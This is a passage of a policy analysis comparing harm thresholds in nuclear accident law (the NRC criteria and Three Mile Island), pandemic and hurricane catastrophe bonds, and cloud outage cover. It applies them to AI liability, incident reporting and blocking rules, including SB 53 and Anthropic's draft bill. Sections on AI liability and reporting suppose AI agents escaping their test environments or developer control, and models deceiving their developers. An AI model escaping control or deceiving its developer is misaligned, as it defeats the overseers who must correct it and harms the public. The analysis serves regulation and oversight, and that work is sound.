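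The injury condition excludes plant workers on the site and anyone whose cancer appears years later. The Energy Department's rule for its contractors, reproduced on FindLaw, uses the same five-person test.

Probable future losses can count toward the two money conditions. Damage means the cost of making property usable again, the loss of its use, its value if it can't be restored, and financial losses from appropriate protective measures, which can include an evacuated family's hotel bill.

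The last condition lets damage spread across many people qualify at a lower total. If a release does $20,000 of damage to each of 50 households, and one person in each bears the loss, the damage qualifies with a total of $1 million. Damage of $400,000 to each of 10 farmers would not qualify, even though it totals $4 million.

### A decision without appeal

The NRC can begin the process itself, or an affected person, the operator or an insurer can petition it to do so. If the NRC does not expect to have enough information within seven days of learning about an accident, it publishes a notice asking for evidence. If it has made no finding 90 days after the notice, the accident is deemed not to qualify, unless the NRC publishes an extension. This default prevents the indefinite uncertainty that followed the Boston Marathon bombing, but it disadvantages victims.

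Courts cannot review the NRC's decision on whether an accident was an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Congress wanted a quick answer so that judges would know which rules applied to the resulting lawsuits, according to the NRC's *Determination* (1980) on Three Mile Island.

### How regulators chose the figures

*Public Law 89-645* (1966), which created the term "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", required both the release and the damage to be "substantial". The U.S. Congress left the numeric thresholds to the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor. The congressional committee behind the law saw no need for special rules in accidents that ordinary tort law could handle. It also acknowledged that the concept would make the law considerably more complex to apply.

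The Atomic Energy Commission published its criteria in October 1968. It decided not to use its existing safety limits for the release test because they included a large safety margin, and a plant could exceed them without hurting anyone. The Commission wanted levels "clearly above" anything expected from normal operation. It also stressed that these levels did not mark the point at which radiation becomes harmful.

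Travers (2000), in *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule and Denial of Petition for Rulemaking*, says that several of the dose figures are based on guides for deciding when to protect the public, for instance by evacuation. The figures must come from earlier guides than the stricter versions the Environmental Protection Agency later issued, because the agency did not exist until 1970.

The regulation explains the damage figures less fully than the release figures. It states that they have a "wholly different basis" but does not explain that basis, so the reason for choosing five people and $5 million is as unclear as the reason for the figures in SB 53.

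The regulators also wrongly assumed that an accident would almost never do enough damage to pass the second test without passing the first. Three Mile Island revealed the mistake eleven years later.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered severe damage. Some radioactive gas escaped, and the governor advised some people living nearby to leave. The NRC published its request for evidence on July 23, received 58 public comments, held a hearing in Harrisburg, and decided on April 16, 1980.

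An NRC staff panel estimated the largest doses that anyone offsite could have received. One calculation assumed a hypothetical person who always moved to the place with the most radiation, and some of the totals required this person to be in two places at once. The resulting doses were still 4 to 25 times lower than the thresholds. The highest dose to a real person was probably around 0.075 rem, less than one-hundredth of the whole-body threshold.

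Lawyers for the residents proposed a more extreme case, in which a child at the site boundary stayed downwind throughout the 43 days of iodine releases and received a thyroid dose that reached the threshold. The NRC replied that no such child could realistically have existed. That seems right, although the regulation's phrase "could have been" exposed leaves room for this kind of argument. The NRC said it would treat the thresholds as guides rather than rigid lines, and would accept a realistic estimate in the range of tens of rem.

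Because the accident did not meet the release test, the NRC made no finding on damage, which it said would have been almost impossible to make. The lawsuits sought compensation for mental suffering, lower property values and lost business, and the NRC doubted that Congress had meant to include losses that occurred without a substantial release.

The accident would probably have met the damage test. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Travers, the NRC's senior staff official, attributed most of the payments made by 2000 to the evacuation. Even if only a tenth of the $71 million counted as damage under the regulation, the total would exceed the $5 million threshold.

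The decision left the lawsuits under ordinary state and federal law. Insurers still advanced living expenses to evacuated families, replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families, and settled a class action over economic losses. A finding that the accident was an extraordinary nuclear occurrence would have mattered more to people who blamed an illness on it, but they would still have had to prove that a very small dose of radiation caused the illness.

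### Three proposals that the NRC withdrew

The NRC said in 1980 that the accident had shown a need to reexamine the criteria. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky thought they reflected an outdated and overly relaxed view of acceptable doses. The advocacy group Public Citizen and its Critical Mass Energy Project had already petitioned for new criteria on behalf of five local residents. In 1985 the NRC proposed three alternatives.

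| Option | Release | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 5 rem to the whole body of someone actually or probably exposed | 100 rads (a measure of absorbed radiation) to five or more people, or economic effects |
| 2 | more than 5 rem to the whole body of someone who was, or could have been, near the site boundary throughout | 100,000 person-rem within 50 miles, or economic effects |
| 3 | more than 10 rads in the air over 24 hours, or contamination that makes property unfit for normal use | no separate test |

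Options 1 and 2 also lowered the limits for individual organs. Their economic criteria used effects that officials could count soon after an accident, such as the number of people evacuated or out of work. Person-rem is the sum of everyone's doses, so 1 million people who each receive 0.1 rem would reach the figure in option 2.

The lower dose limit of 5 rem might not have changed the result at Three Mile Island. The panel's upper estimate from actual measurements was about 1.4 rem, one-fourteenth of the whole-body threshold.

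The NRC received 27 comments, and eight of the ten that addressed whether to change the criteria opposed a change. In October 2000 the NRC withdrew the proposal and denied the petition. Its staff had argued that 5 rem was too close to what a worker could lawfully receive, and that option 3 broke the statute's requirement of two separate findings. Both objections are fair. The staff also argued, much less convincingly, that difficulty in applying the criteria was no reason to change them because Congress had expected it. Congress could have expected this without wanting the NRC to preserve the difficulty.

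### Old dollar figures and a test nobody has met

The damage figures are the same as in 1968, but consumer prices are now about 9.5 times as high.

| Damage | Figure in force | 1968 value in 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|
| To one person | $2.5 million | about $24 million |
| To everyone together | $5 million | about $48 million |
| To each of 50 people | $5,000 | about $48,000 |
| Total for the 50-person test | $1 million | about $9.5 million |

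Inflation has made the damage test much easier to pass. Contamination that made 13 houses worth $400,000 each unusable would now be enough. The $5 million threshold was nearly 1 percent of the $560 million available for claims at the time of Three Mile Island, and is about 0.03 percent of the amount available today.

Critics nevertheless consider the whole test far too strict, because no accident has met it. Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) attacked the NRC for taking two decades to rule that a meltdown was not extraordinary. The lack of any finding is weak evidence of that by itself, since Congress wanted the test for exceptional accidents and American power plants have had very few. An accident like Chernobyl would easily meet it. The stronger criticism is that an accident can force thousands of people from their homes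 and still fail the test because little radiation escaped. To help those people, Congress would have to let severe damage qualify without a large release, because lower dollar figures would leave the release requirement in place.

The criteria were still in force in August 2026, while the NRC was rewriting most of its rules under a presidential order. Two proposals would amend Part 140. One is the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors with Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). The other would change materials licensing and is covered in Patel's *NRC Proposes Licensing Rewrite for Advanced Nuclear Fuel Infrastructure* (2026). These amendments might not affect the criteria, because Part 140 also contains the insurance requirements for nuclear licensees.

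### What would count as a release of AI

Proposals to copy Price-Anderson for AI liability need a substitute for the release test, because AI has no unit like the rem. The closest equivalent is a loss of control, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or an agent getting out of its test environment. Investigators could establish whether either had happened and count the outside systems the agent entered, but the size of an escape would be a poor guide to its danger, since a thief needs only one complete copy of the weights and copies don't become weaker as they spread. Many harms would also involve no release. If a paying customer used a model to design a pathogen, a law that required both a release and damage would exclude the victims, much as the NRC's test excluded the people evacuated around Three Mile Island. Legislators should therefore waive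 proof of fault when an escape causes damage above a modest threshold, but not require an escape for every claim. The waiver is appropriate for escapes because the developer controls the security and holds the logs that a victim would need to prove negligence. Harm from ordinary use would need a separate rule.

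## Pandemic and catastrophe bonds that pay on a measurement

The NRC took more than a year to decide that Three Mile Island was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. A parametric trigger avoids such delays by making payment depend on a measurement instead of an assessment of the damage. The measurement might be a hurricane's air pressure, for example, or the number of deaths that the World Health Organization (WHO) reports.

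Governments often buy this cover through catastrophe bonds. Investors hand over the whole sum at the start, say $150 million, and earn interest plus a "risk margin", which the country pays as its insurance premium. If a named source reports a value past the agreed threshold, the investors lose some or all of their principal and the country receives it. Otherwise, they get their principal back when the bond matures. A calculation agent, usually a firm that models disasters, applies the payout formula. Applying it is much simpler than interpreting the event clauses in loss-based reinsurance, which can take years of litigation.

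The drawback is basis risk, the chance that the measured trigger and the real loss disagree.

| | Large loss | Small loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger met | payment, as intended (Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa, 2025) | payment for little damage, as when a very intense storm crosses the measured area but stays out at sea |
| Trigger not met | no payment despite serious damage (Jamaica after Hurricane Beryl, 2024) | no payment, as intended |

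Investors bear the cost of the disagreement in the top right cell, and disaster victims bear it in the bottom left.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds of 2017

International money arrived slowly during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, so the World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility. In July 2017 the facility bought insurance for the world's poorest countries, with $320 million of cover from bonds and $105 million from swaps, contracts under which the other party pays if the same conditions are met. The Bank justified the scheme by saying it could have released $100 million by July 2014, early in the epidemic, according to a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News, *World Bank launches 'pandemic bond' to tackle major outbreaks*.

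| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Diseases | pandemic flu, coronaviruses | Ebola and related viruses, coronaviruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo fever |
| Modeled chance of a payout each year | 4.92 percent | 9.44 percent |
| Risk margin | 6.9 percent | 11.5 percent |

The probabilities and margins come from *IBRD CAR 111-112*, an entry in the catastrophe bond directory of Artemis, a trade news site. Pension funds bought 42 percent of the riskier Class B, according to the World Bank (2017).

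An outbreak had to meet several conditions at once to trigger a payout. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus, and Next Finance's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* gives the higher death count required for Class A.

| Test | Line | When COVID-19 passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 250, on a rolling count | by late February 2020 |
| Deaths in countries that can borrow from the Bank | 250 for Class B, 2,500 for Class A | by late February |
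| Spread | at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries | around February 27, when Iran reported its 26th death |
| Confirmation | more than 20 percent of cases confirmed | by March 31 |
| Time | 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak | March 23 |
| Growth | exponential growth in total cases across the Bank's borrowing countries | March 31, as reported on April 16 |

The Bank chose the tests with the WHO, using historical data on each disease.

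### Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo

An Ebola outbreak that began in eastern Congo in August 2018 killed more than 2,000 people before it ended in June 2020, but the insurance paid nothing.

By December 2018 confirmed deaths had passed the threshold for a 30 percent payout from Class B, according to Artemis. By June 2019 there were almost 1,400, enough for 60 percent. If the swaps had paid at the same rate as the bonds, the 60 percent payout would have totaled $90 million. But a payout also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. The virus reached Uganda that month and killed only a few people there.

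The Bank can fairly say that it had bought insurance against cross-border outbreaks and that this one hardly crossed a border. But the condition was perverse as public policy, because money does the most good while an outbreak is still in one country, and the better the responders contained this one, the less likely they were to be paid.

Donors could also approve grants from the facility's cash window without waiting for the insurance tests. This discretionary part of the scheme worked when the automatic part did not, paying $50 million for this outbreak and $11.4 million for an earlier one in Congo in 2018.

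### Why COVID-19 took until April

COVID-19 had passed the tests for deaths and spread by the end of February 2020, but the 12-week rule delayed any payout until late March. Cases that double every week multiply by about 4,000 (2^12) in 12 weeks.

The growth test added more delay. AIR Worldwide, the calculation agent, had to compare one week's figures with the next week's and report three days later. Twelve weeks, two weeks of growth data and three days add up to 101 days, so under this formula the bonds could not have paid out during the first three months of any coronavirus outbreak.

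Growth was not positive in the first calculation, in early April. Artemis suggests this may have been because case numbers were falling in China. China's cases counted toward the total because China can borrow from the Bank, although it was not among the poorest countries that could receive the money. In the second calculation, growth had turned positive in the week beginning March 31.

Investors expected this more than six weeks before AIR's report. By March 2, some offers for Class B bonds were as low as 5 cents on the dollar.

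Class B lost everything, but Class A lost only 16.67 percent, its maximum for a coronavirus:

payout = 0.1667 × ($225 million + $50 million) + $95 million + $55 million = $195.84 million

The swaps paid their share in April, and the bonds were due to pay theirs on May 15, according to ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020). The facility divided the money among 64 countries, according to the World Bank's *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries* (2020). The average was about $3 million per country, and the countries had received all of the money by the end of September.

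### The critics and the end of the scheme

Disaster-aid specialists criticized the delay. Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica’s World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024) quotes Iolanda Fresnillo of the campaign group Eurodad, who argues more broadly that the sellers of such bonds define the triggers to benefit investors instead of the people a disaster harms.

The Bank argues that the money came early for the countries it was meant to help. When COVID-19 met the last condition, the poorest countries had reported 4,653 cases, 0.62 percent of the world's total. The argument is reasonable, but countries that do little testing also report few cases, so the figure probably understates how far the virus had spread. A trigger based on reported cases has the same weakness, because a country can't show that an outbreak is growing if it can't test for the disease.

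The Bank also notes that donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and the insurance paid out $195.84 million. That gain was partly luck. The modeled expected loss was 3.57 percent a year for Class A and 7.74 percent for Class B. If the swaps carried the same risk as the bonds, the expected payout over three years was about $64 million, so donors paid roughly $1.70 per dollar of expected payout. That markup is fairly low for a catastrophe bond. The scheme's real failing was that it paid too late and left out the Ebola outbreak.

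The Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020, and closed the facility in April 2021. Its fact sheet gives no reason. Bretton Woods Project links the decision to the delayed payments. Cost may also have mattered, since investors who had just lost $132.5 million would probably have demanded a much higher margin during a pandemic.

Later emergency money has come as grants. The Pandemic Fund's *Emergency Financing Procedures* (2025) provide for fast, flexible financing without bondholders. The fund made grants available in 2026 after another strain of Ebola crossed borders in Central and Eastern Africa and the WHO declared an international emergency on May 17, allAfrica reported. Countries had to request the money, but the grants did not require a 12-week wait or 20 deaths in a second country.

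### Two hurricanes in Jamaica

Jamaica's bonds use a simpler trigger. A grid divides the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with its own threshold for a storm's central pressure. Lower pressure generally means stronger winds. If a storm crosses a box with its pressure at or below the threshold, the bond pays between 30 and 100 percent of its principal, depending on the pressure and the box.

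Jamaica's $150 million catastrophe bond paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl passed just south of the island in July 2024, although the government declared the whole island a disaster area. The bond would have paid only if the storm's air pressure had been low enough as it crossed one of the boxes marked on a map. Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe* reported that Beryl's pressure was 959 millibars at its closest, and that it appeared to have crossed two boxes with thresholds of 950 and 940 millibars. Insurance Journal reported that the fund manager Plenum counted six boxes but agreed that the pressure was too high in all of them.

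The next closest box had a threshold of 960 millibars, so a slightly more northerly track could have triggered a payout to Jamaica of at least $45 million.

CVF-V20's *Insights Financial Protection* (2024), from a group of climate-vulnerable countries, called on the World Bank to make the triggers more flexible. George Richardson of the World Bank Treasury replied to such criticism that a bond that pays more often is less attractive to investors. Jamaica also had other money to draw on. Its disaster funds and insurance totaled $1.6 billion, according to Fortune (2024), and the bond was only the top layer, meant for the rarest storms. The lack of a payout is therefore easier to defend than it was for Ebola, whose victims had no comparable safety net.

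Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica directly in October 2025. It crossed the grid at 892 millibars, and the bond paid its full $150 million (Artemis, *Jamaica to receive full $150m payout from parametric cat bond*). AIR used the pressure and track published by the US National Hurricane Center (World Bank, 2025). The agent confirmed the payout nine days after landfall, and Jamaica had the money by December (You, *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*). Few loss-based policies could pay that much so quickly after a storm that had blocked roads and cut power.

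### How modelers choose the line

Too few hurricanes have hit Jamaica for a modeling firm to set the payout thresholds from the island's history alone, so it uses past storms and physics to simulate thousands of years of hurricanes. It runs each simulated storm across the grid and counts the payouts. If the bond would be too expensive or pay too rarely, the designers move the thresholds and count again.

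The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) gives the results for the $200 million bond that replaced the one Melissa used up. Applied to 10,000 simulated years, they would look like this:

- 386 years have a payout, which gives a yearly chance of 3.86 percent, or about once in 26 years.
- 108 of those years have a full payout, or about once in 93 years.
- The payouts add up to 248 times the principal, an expected loss of 2.48 percent a year.

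The other 278 years must therefore pay about half the principal on average.

| Bond | Cover | Chance of a payout each year | Expected loss | Risk margin | Margin divided by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $185 million | 2.37 percent | 1.52 percent | 4.4 percent | 2.9 |
| 2024 | $150 million | 2.34 percent | 1.5 percent | 7 percent | 4.7 |
| 2026 | $200 million | 3.86 percent | 2.48 percent | 6.75 percent | 2.7 |

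The chance of a payout was almost the same in 2021 and 2024, which suggests that the designers were aiming for a payout about once in 42 years. The 2021 figures come from the World Bank's *Case Study Jamaica Cat Bond*.

The table also shows that a looser trigger would cost Jamaica more. At 6.75 percent, the 2026 bond costs $13.5 million a year. If covering storms like Beryl doubled the expected loss, and investors still charged 2.7 times that loss, the premium would rise to about $27 million a year.

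These probabilities are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. In the World Bank's *Prospectus Supplement* (2021), AIR warned that its estimates were illustrative and that a real storm might differ from any it had simulated. Jamaica changed modelers in 2026, and Artemis' *Jamaica returns for new $150m World Bank cat bond* cautions that this makes the new expected loss hard to compare with the old one. The higher figure could reflect a looser trigger, a different model or both. Pandemic models are even weaker, because each virus has caused far fewer outbreaks than there have been Atlantic hurricanes.

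### Parametric cover for cloud outages

Cyber insurance is the nearest test of whether this method works for digital harm. So far investors have mostly preferred bonds based on actual losses. *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain, 2024) lists ten deals from January 2023 to September 2024, worth about $1 billion in total. Seven were tied to the insurer's own losses, two were tied to the whole industry's losses, and one, worth $13.75 million, was parametric.

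That deal was Cumulus Re, which protects the reinsurer Hannover Re against long outages of cloud services run by Amazon, Microsoft or Google. It has grown to $35 million for 2026–27 and did not pay in its first two years, according to Parametrix's *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger* (2026). Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services, designed the bond, supplies the measurements and calculates any payout. The company had records of more than 2,600 past outages, according to its *Cumulus Re Cat Bond Renews* (2025).

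The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on October 20, 2025 shows how hard it can be to measure even the length of an outage. Amazon took almost 15 hours to restore everything, but Parametrix put the period of complete unavailability at about 2.5 hours, as Artemis' *Amazon AWS outage not a catastrophe for parametric cyber* (2025) reported. AWS itself lists separate failures with different start and end times. The bond reportedly pays only if an outage lasts 24 hours and also meets tests for severity, so it did not pay the reinsurer by any of these measurements. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD Outages* cites an estimate of $38 million to $581 million in insured losses. Parametric policies with lower thresholds did pay some businesses, according to Parametrix's *AWS Outage* (2025).

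Insurers are now selling more of this cover to businesses. AIG began offering parametric cloud outage insurance in August 2026 (Willard, 2026, *AIG launches parametric cloud outage insurance working with Parametrix*). The bond market has been slower. By early September, nobody had issued a cyber catastrophe bond in the main tradable format in 2026, according to *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026).

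### AI quantities that a trigger could use

A parametric trigger needs a measuring body with no stake in the result and a record of events long enough to set the threshold, and few quantities measured in AI have either.

| Quantity | Neutral measurement | Event record |
|---|---|---|
| Hours that an AI service is down | possible, by outside monitoring | thousands of cloud outages, fewer for AI services |
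| Market price of AI chips | possible, from sales data | a few years |
| Incidents reported under SB 53 | no, since developers write the reports | very short |
| Deaths or damage caused by AI | no, since someone must first investigate the cause | almost none on the scale of SB 53's thresholds |

Insurers have started with quantities that are easy to observe. The underwriter Arbol launched cover for the resale value of AI chips in November 2026 (Willard 2026, *Arbol launches parametric insurance for GPU residual value risk*). It had already designed a policy for government bans on building data centers (Evans 2026, *Arbol launches parametric insurance for gov-imposed data center construction moratoriums*). Both policies protect investors in AI rather than people harmed by it. Parametric cover for outages of AI services could work now, for instance for a hospital that relies on one, if the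 firm measuring the outage did not also sell the policy. A bond that paid after AI caused 50 deaths would not work, because health authorities can count deaths but no instrument measures whether AI caused them, and modelers have no record of such events on which to base simulations. If Congress wanted fast relief after an AI disaster, it could copy the pandemic facility's cash window by letting an official release a limited sum within days, and leave larger payments to a slower finding of cause and loss.

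## Thresholds for paying, for reporting and for preventing harm

A threshold that works well for paying compensation can be far too high for reporting accidents or preventing them.

A compensation threshold can be high because officials apply it to harm that has already happened. They can count the harm, and people whose losses fall just below the threshold may still have insurance or savings. A reporting threshold should be low, since a report gives the authority information and usually takes the company only some staff time. A prevention trigger is much harder to express as a number, because the authority can only estimate the harm and has to consider how likely it is as well as how bad it would be.

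| Purpose | When the number applies | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying | after the harm | public money covers losses that owners could bear | people with serious losses get nothing |
| Reporting | after the harm or a near miss | staff waste time on trivial reports | the authority misses warnings |
| Preventing | before the harm | the authority stops useful activities over small risks | the authority has to let a harm happen that it saw coming |

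### Proposals for AI liability and insurance

Some scholars want AI developers to pay for risks as well as for actual losses. Gabriel Weil points out in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a court can't collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer. Weil would therefore let courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where the same failure could have caused a harm too large to compensate.

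Suppose an escape by an AI agent usually does $2 million of damage, but one in 1,000 does $100 billion, which no developer could pay. Courts could make developers pay for the whole risk by adding about $100 million in punitive damages in each of the smaller cases. But a court would need to know the chance of a $100 billion escape, which nobody has measured. American courts also generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so judges or legislators would have to change that rule.

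Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) follows the Price-Anderson Act more closely. Trout would make developers liable for "critical AI occurrences" without proof of fault, up to a limit, and require them to insure against that liability. Only the developer would be liable, so victims would not have to work out whether to sue the developer or the company that used its model. The definition of a critical AI occurrence covers events that cause catastrophic losses and near misses that easily could have, whereas the Price-Anderson test requires both a large release and substantial damage.

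Price-Anderson's pooling of losses would be harder to copy, because it relies on 95 reactors to share $15 billion. If five AI developers shared that amount, each would owe $3 billion.

A second paper by Trout, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes that the government insure developers against the largest losses and charge each of them a fee based on its risk. If a developer's models had a 1 percent chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, its fee would be about $500 million a year. Cutting the chance to 0.4 percent would save the developer $300 million of that. The US terrorism insurance program creates no such incentive, because it charges insurers nothing in advance. Trout would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers, with rewards designed to encourage honest answers. A survey is probably better than no estimate, but experts can honestly disagree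 about such a risk by a factor of 100, and the fee would vary just as much.

### What the state definitions require

Illinois adopted the same figures as California and New York in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

In all three states, the definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines what large developers must cover in their published safety frameworks. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck) lists the other duties. For example, developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and large developers in California must send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use of their models. High thresholds cause few problems for the safety frameworks, because they keep the frameworks focused on the worst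 cases.

California's penalties apply to a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. The law does not set a level of risk at which a developer must keep a model off the market.

The table combines Gluck's comparison with details of the Illinois law from the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

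| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | none | none | yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

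The incident-reporting rules mostly do not use the 50-person figure. California and New York define four kinds of "critical safety incident", and only one of them, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, has to reach that scale. The definition also includes a loss of control that injures even one person, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The 24-hour deadline applies even if only one person is in danger.

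California's definition makes the theft of a model's weights reportable only once it has led to a death or injury, so the warning comes late. Under the policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, the theft alone would be reportable, but developers would have 15 days to report it, compared with the three days that New York and Illinois allow for reportable incidents.

### "Serious incidents" in the EU's AI Act

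The EU's AI Act has a reporting threshold with almost no numbers. It defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

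For high-risk systems, the provider normally has 15 days to report, but only 10 after a death and 2 after a disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay.

The definition covers harms that the American laws leave out, such as a hiring system that unlawfully rejects women. But its adjectives can exclude as many harms as a numeric threshold would. If an AI agent stopped 2 million people from making payments for a day, the disruption would be serious but probably not irreversible, so the infrastructure condition would not apply. The provider would then have to argue about whether the outage had seriously harmed property. Requiring irreversibility makes little sense in a rule meant to gather information, since regulators may learn the most from disruptions that engineers managed to reverse.

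### Probability times harm

For prevention, a simple rule is to stop an activity if

p × H > C

where p is the probability of the harm, H is its size and C is the cost of stopping. The rule assumes that stopping would prevent all of the harm. If thieves already have a copy of a model, for instance, H should include only the harm that blocking the original would still prevent.

A fixed minimum for H can reverse the result. Suppose one model has a 95 percent chance of causing $900 million in damage, and another has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion.

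| | Near-certain harm | Unlikely but enormous harm |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 95 percent | 1 percent |
| Damage if it happens | $900 million | $50 billion |
| Expected damage (p × H) | $855 million | $500 million |
| Above a $1 billion floor? | no | yes |
| Worth stopping at a cost of $200 million? | yes | yes |
| Worth stopping at a cost of $600 million? | yes | no |

If stopping either model costs $600 million, the authority should stop only the one that will almost certainly do damage. The floor would let it stop only the other one. A law could fix this by applying no minimum, or a much lower one, and requiring a probability that falls as the harm grows. The same rule gives that probability:

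p > C / H

A halt that costs $200 million is worthwhile if the chance of a $50 billion harm is above 0.4 percent, or if the chance of a $900 million harm is above about 22 percent. A short halt costs less, so weaker evidence can justify it. At a cost of $20 million, the thresholds fall to 0.04 percent and 2.2 percent.

Including deaths in a total monetary loss requires a money value for each life saved. The US Department of Transportation used $13.7 million in 2024. At that value, an incident that killed 49 people and did $999 million of damage would count as a loss of about $1.67 billion, although it would fall below both of SB 53's thresholds.

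The rule's weak point is the estimate of p. If experts put the chance of the $50 billion harm anywhere between 0.1 and 10 percent, the expected damage ranges from $50 million to $5 billion, and the answer depends on which experts the authority believes. The rule also treats a loss that society can recover from like one it can't. Many people would pay more than the expected damage to avoid a permanent loss of control over AI, which seems reasonable. A severity floor solves neither problem, because someone still has to judge how likely the harm is. Britain's 50-death criterion for industrial sites includes a frequency as well as a death toll.

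### American powers to stop an activity in advance

Older American laws generally let the government act against an imminent danger without requiring a minimum number of victims. The tests in four of these laws are below.

| Law | Danger required | Who can stop the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Product Safety Act, section 12 | "imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness, or severe personal injury" | a court, at the safety commission's request |
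| Toxic Substances Control Act, section 7 | an imminent and unreasonable risk of serious or widespread injury to health or the environment | a court, at EPA's request |
| Mine Act, section 107 | a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can correct it | a federal inspector, on the spot |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act, section 13 | a danger that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement can remove it | a court, at the labor secretary's request |

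A trench about to collapse on one worker meets the workplace law's threshold. The chemical law's word "widespread" comes closest to a numeric threshold, but a risk of serious injury qualifies even if it is not widespread.

The Consumer Product Safety Act bases a reporting threshold on a count of past harm. A manufacturer must report a product model after three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries end in settlements or in judgments for the plaintiffs within a two-year period. The Mine Act has a numeric threshold for prevention. If the air at a working place in a coal mine contains 1.5 percent methane or more, the operator must withdraw the miners from the endangered area and cut the power. This threshold uses a direct measurement of the hazard, so nobody has to predict how many miners an explosion would kill.

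The clearest exception is in the regulation of rocket launches, which uses a casualty figure to prevent harm. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2020 licensing rules, which are regulations and not a statute, limit the expected number of casualties among the general public to 1 in 10,000 per launch. The expected number is the number of casualties multiplied by their probability, and the rules set no minimum number of victims. A launch with a 1 in a million chance of causing 100 casualties is therefore exactly at the limit, and so is one with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a single casualty. Regulators can use this limit because they can calculate where debris would fall and how many people live there.

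The older laws need no floor partly because most of the halts they allow are narrow. Closing one section of a mine costs little compared with blocking an AI model that millions of people use. This difference is a fair reason to demand stronger evidence before blocking a model, but the cost should enter the decision directly, as C does in the rule above.

### Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026

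The draft bill that Anthropic gave to members of Congress, which Politico published on October 16, would use SB 53's figures as a threshold for blocking a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, there must be a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

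The process would have three steps:

1. An independent evaluator who finds an imminent risk reports it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
2. Commerce asks a federal court in Washington to block the model, and makes its own case for doing so.
3. A judge decides.

No other department, agency or official could suspend the model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

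The draft would make it hard to stop either model in the earlier example. The near-certain $900 million harm is too small to meet the threshold, and a judge might not consider a 1 percent chance of a $50 billion harm imminent. TechSpot also criticized the threshold, remarking that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths were apparently not a problem.

Critics have concentrated more on the court procedure. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators (Hashim 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The judge would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public, which is C in the rule above. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use, which is p × H. A judge who had just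 found an imminent risk of 50 deaths would hardly ignore that harm, but the wording still favors the developer. The Toxic Substances Control Act does the reverse. Since 2016 it has required courts to judge whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable without considering costs.

Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits. Anthropic had warned of such "evaluator shopping" in its June framework and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. The draft would also override state laws such as SB 53 without letting Commerce set standards for evaluators or for safe models. Nat Purser of AVERI argues that a federal law that displaces state rules should at least be able to evolve.

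### The company's reasons

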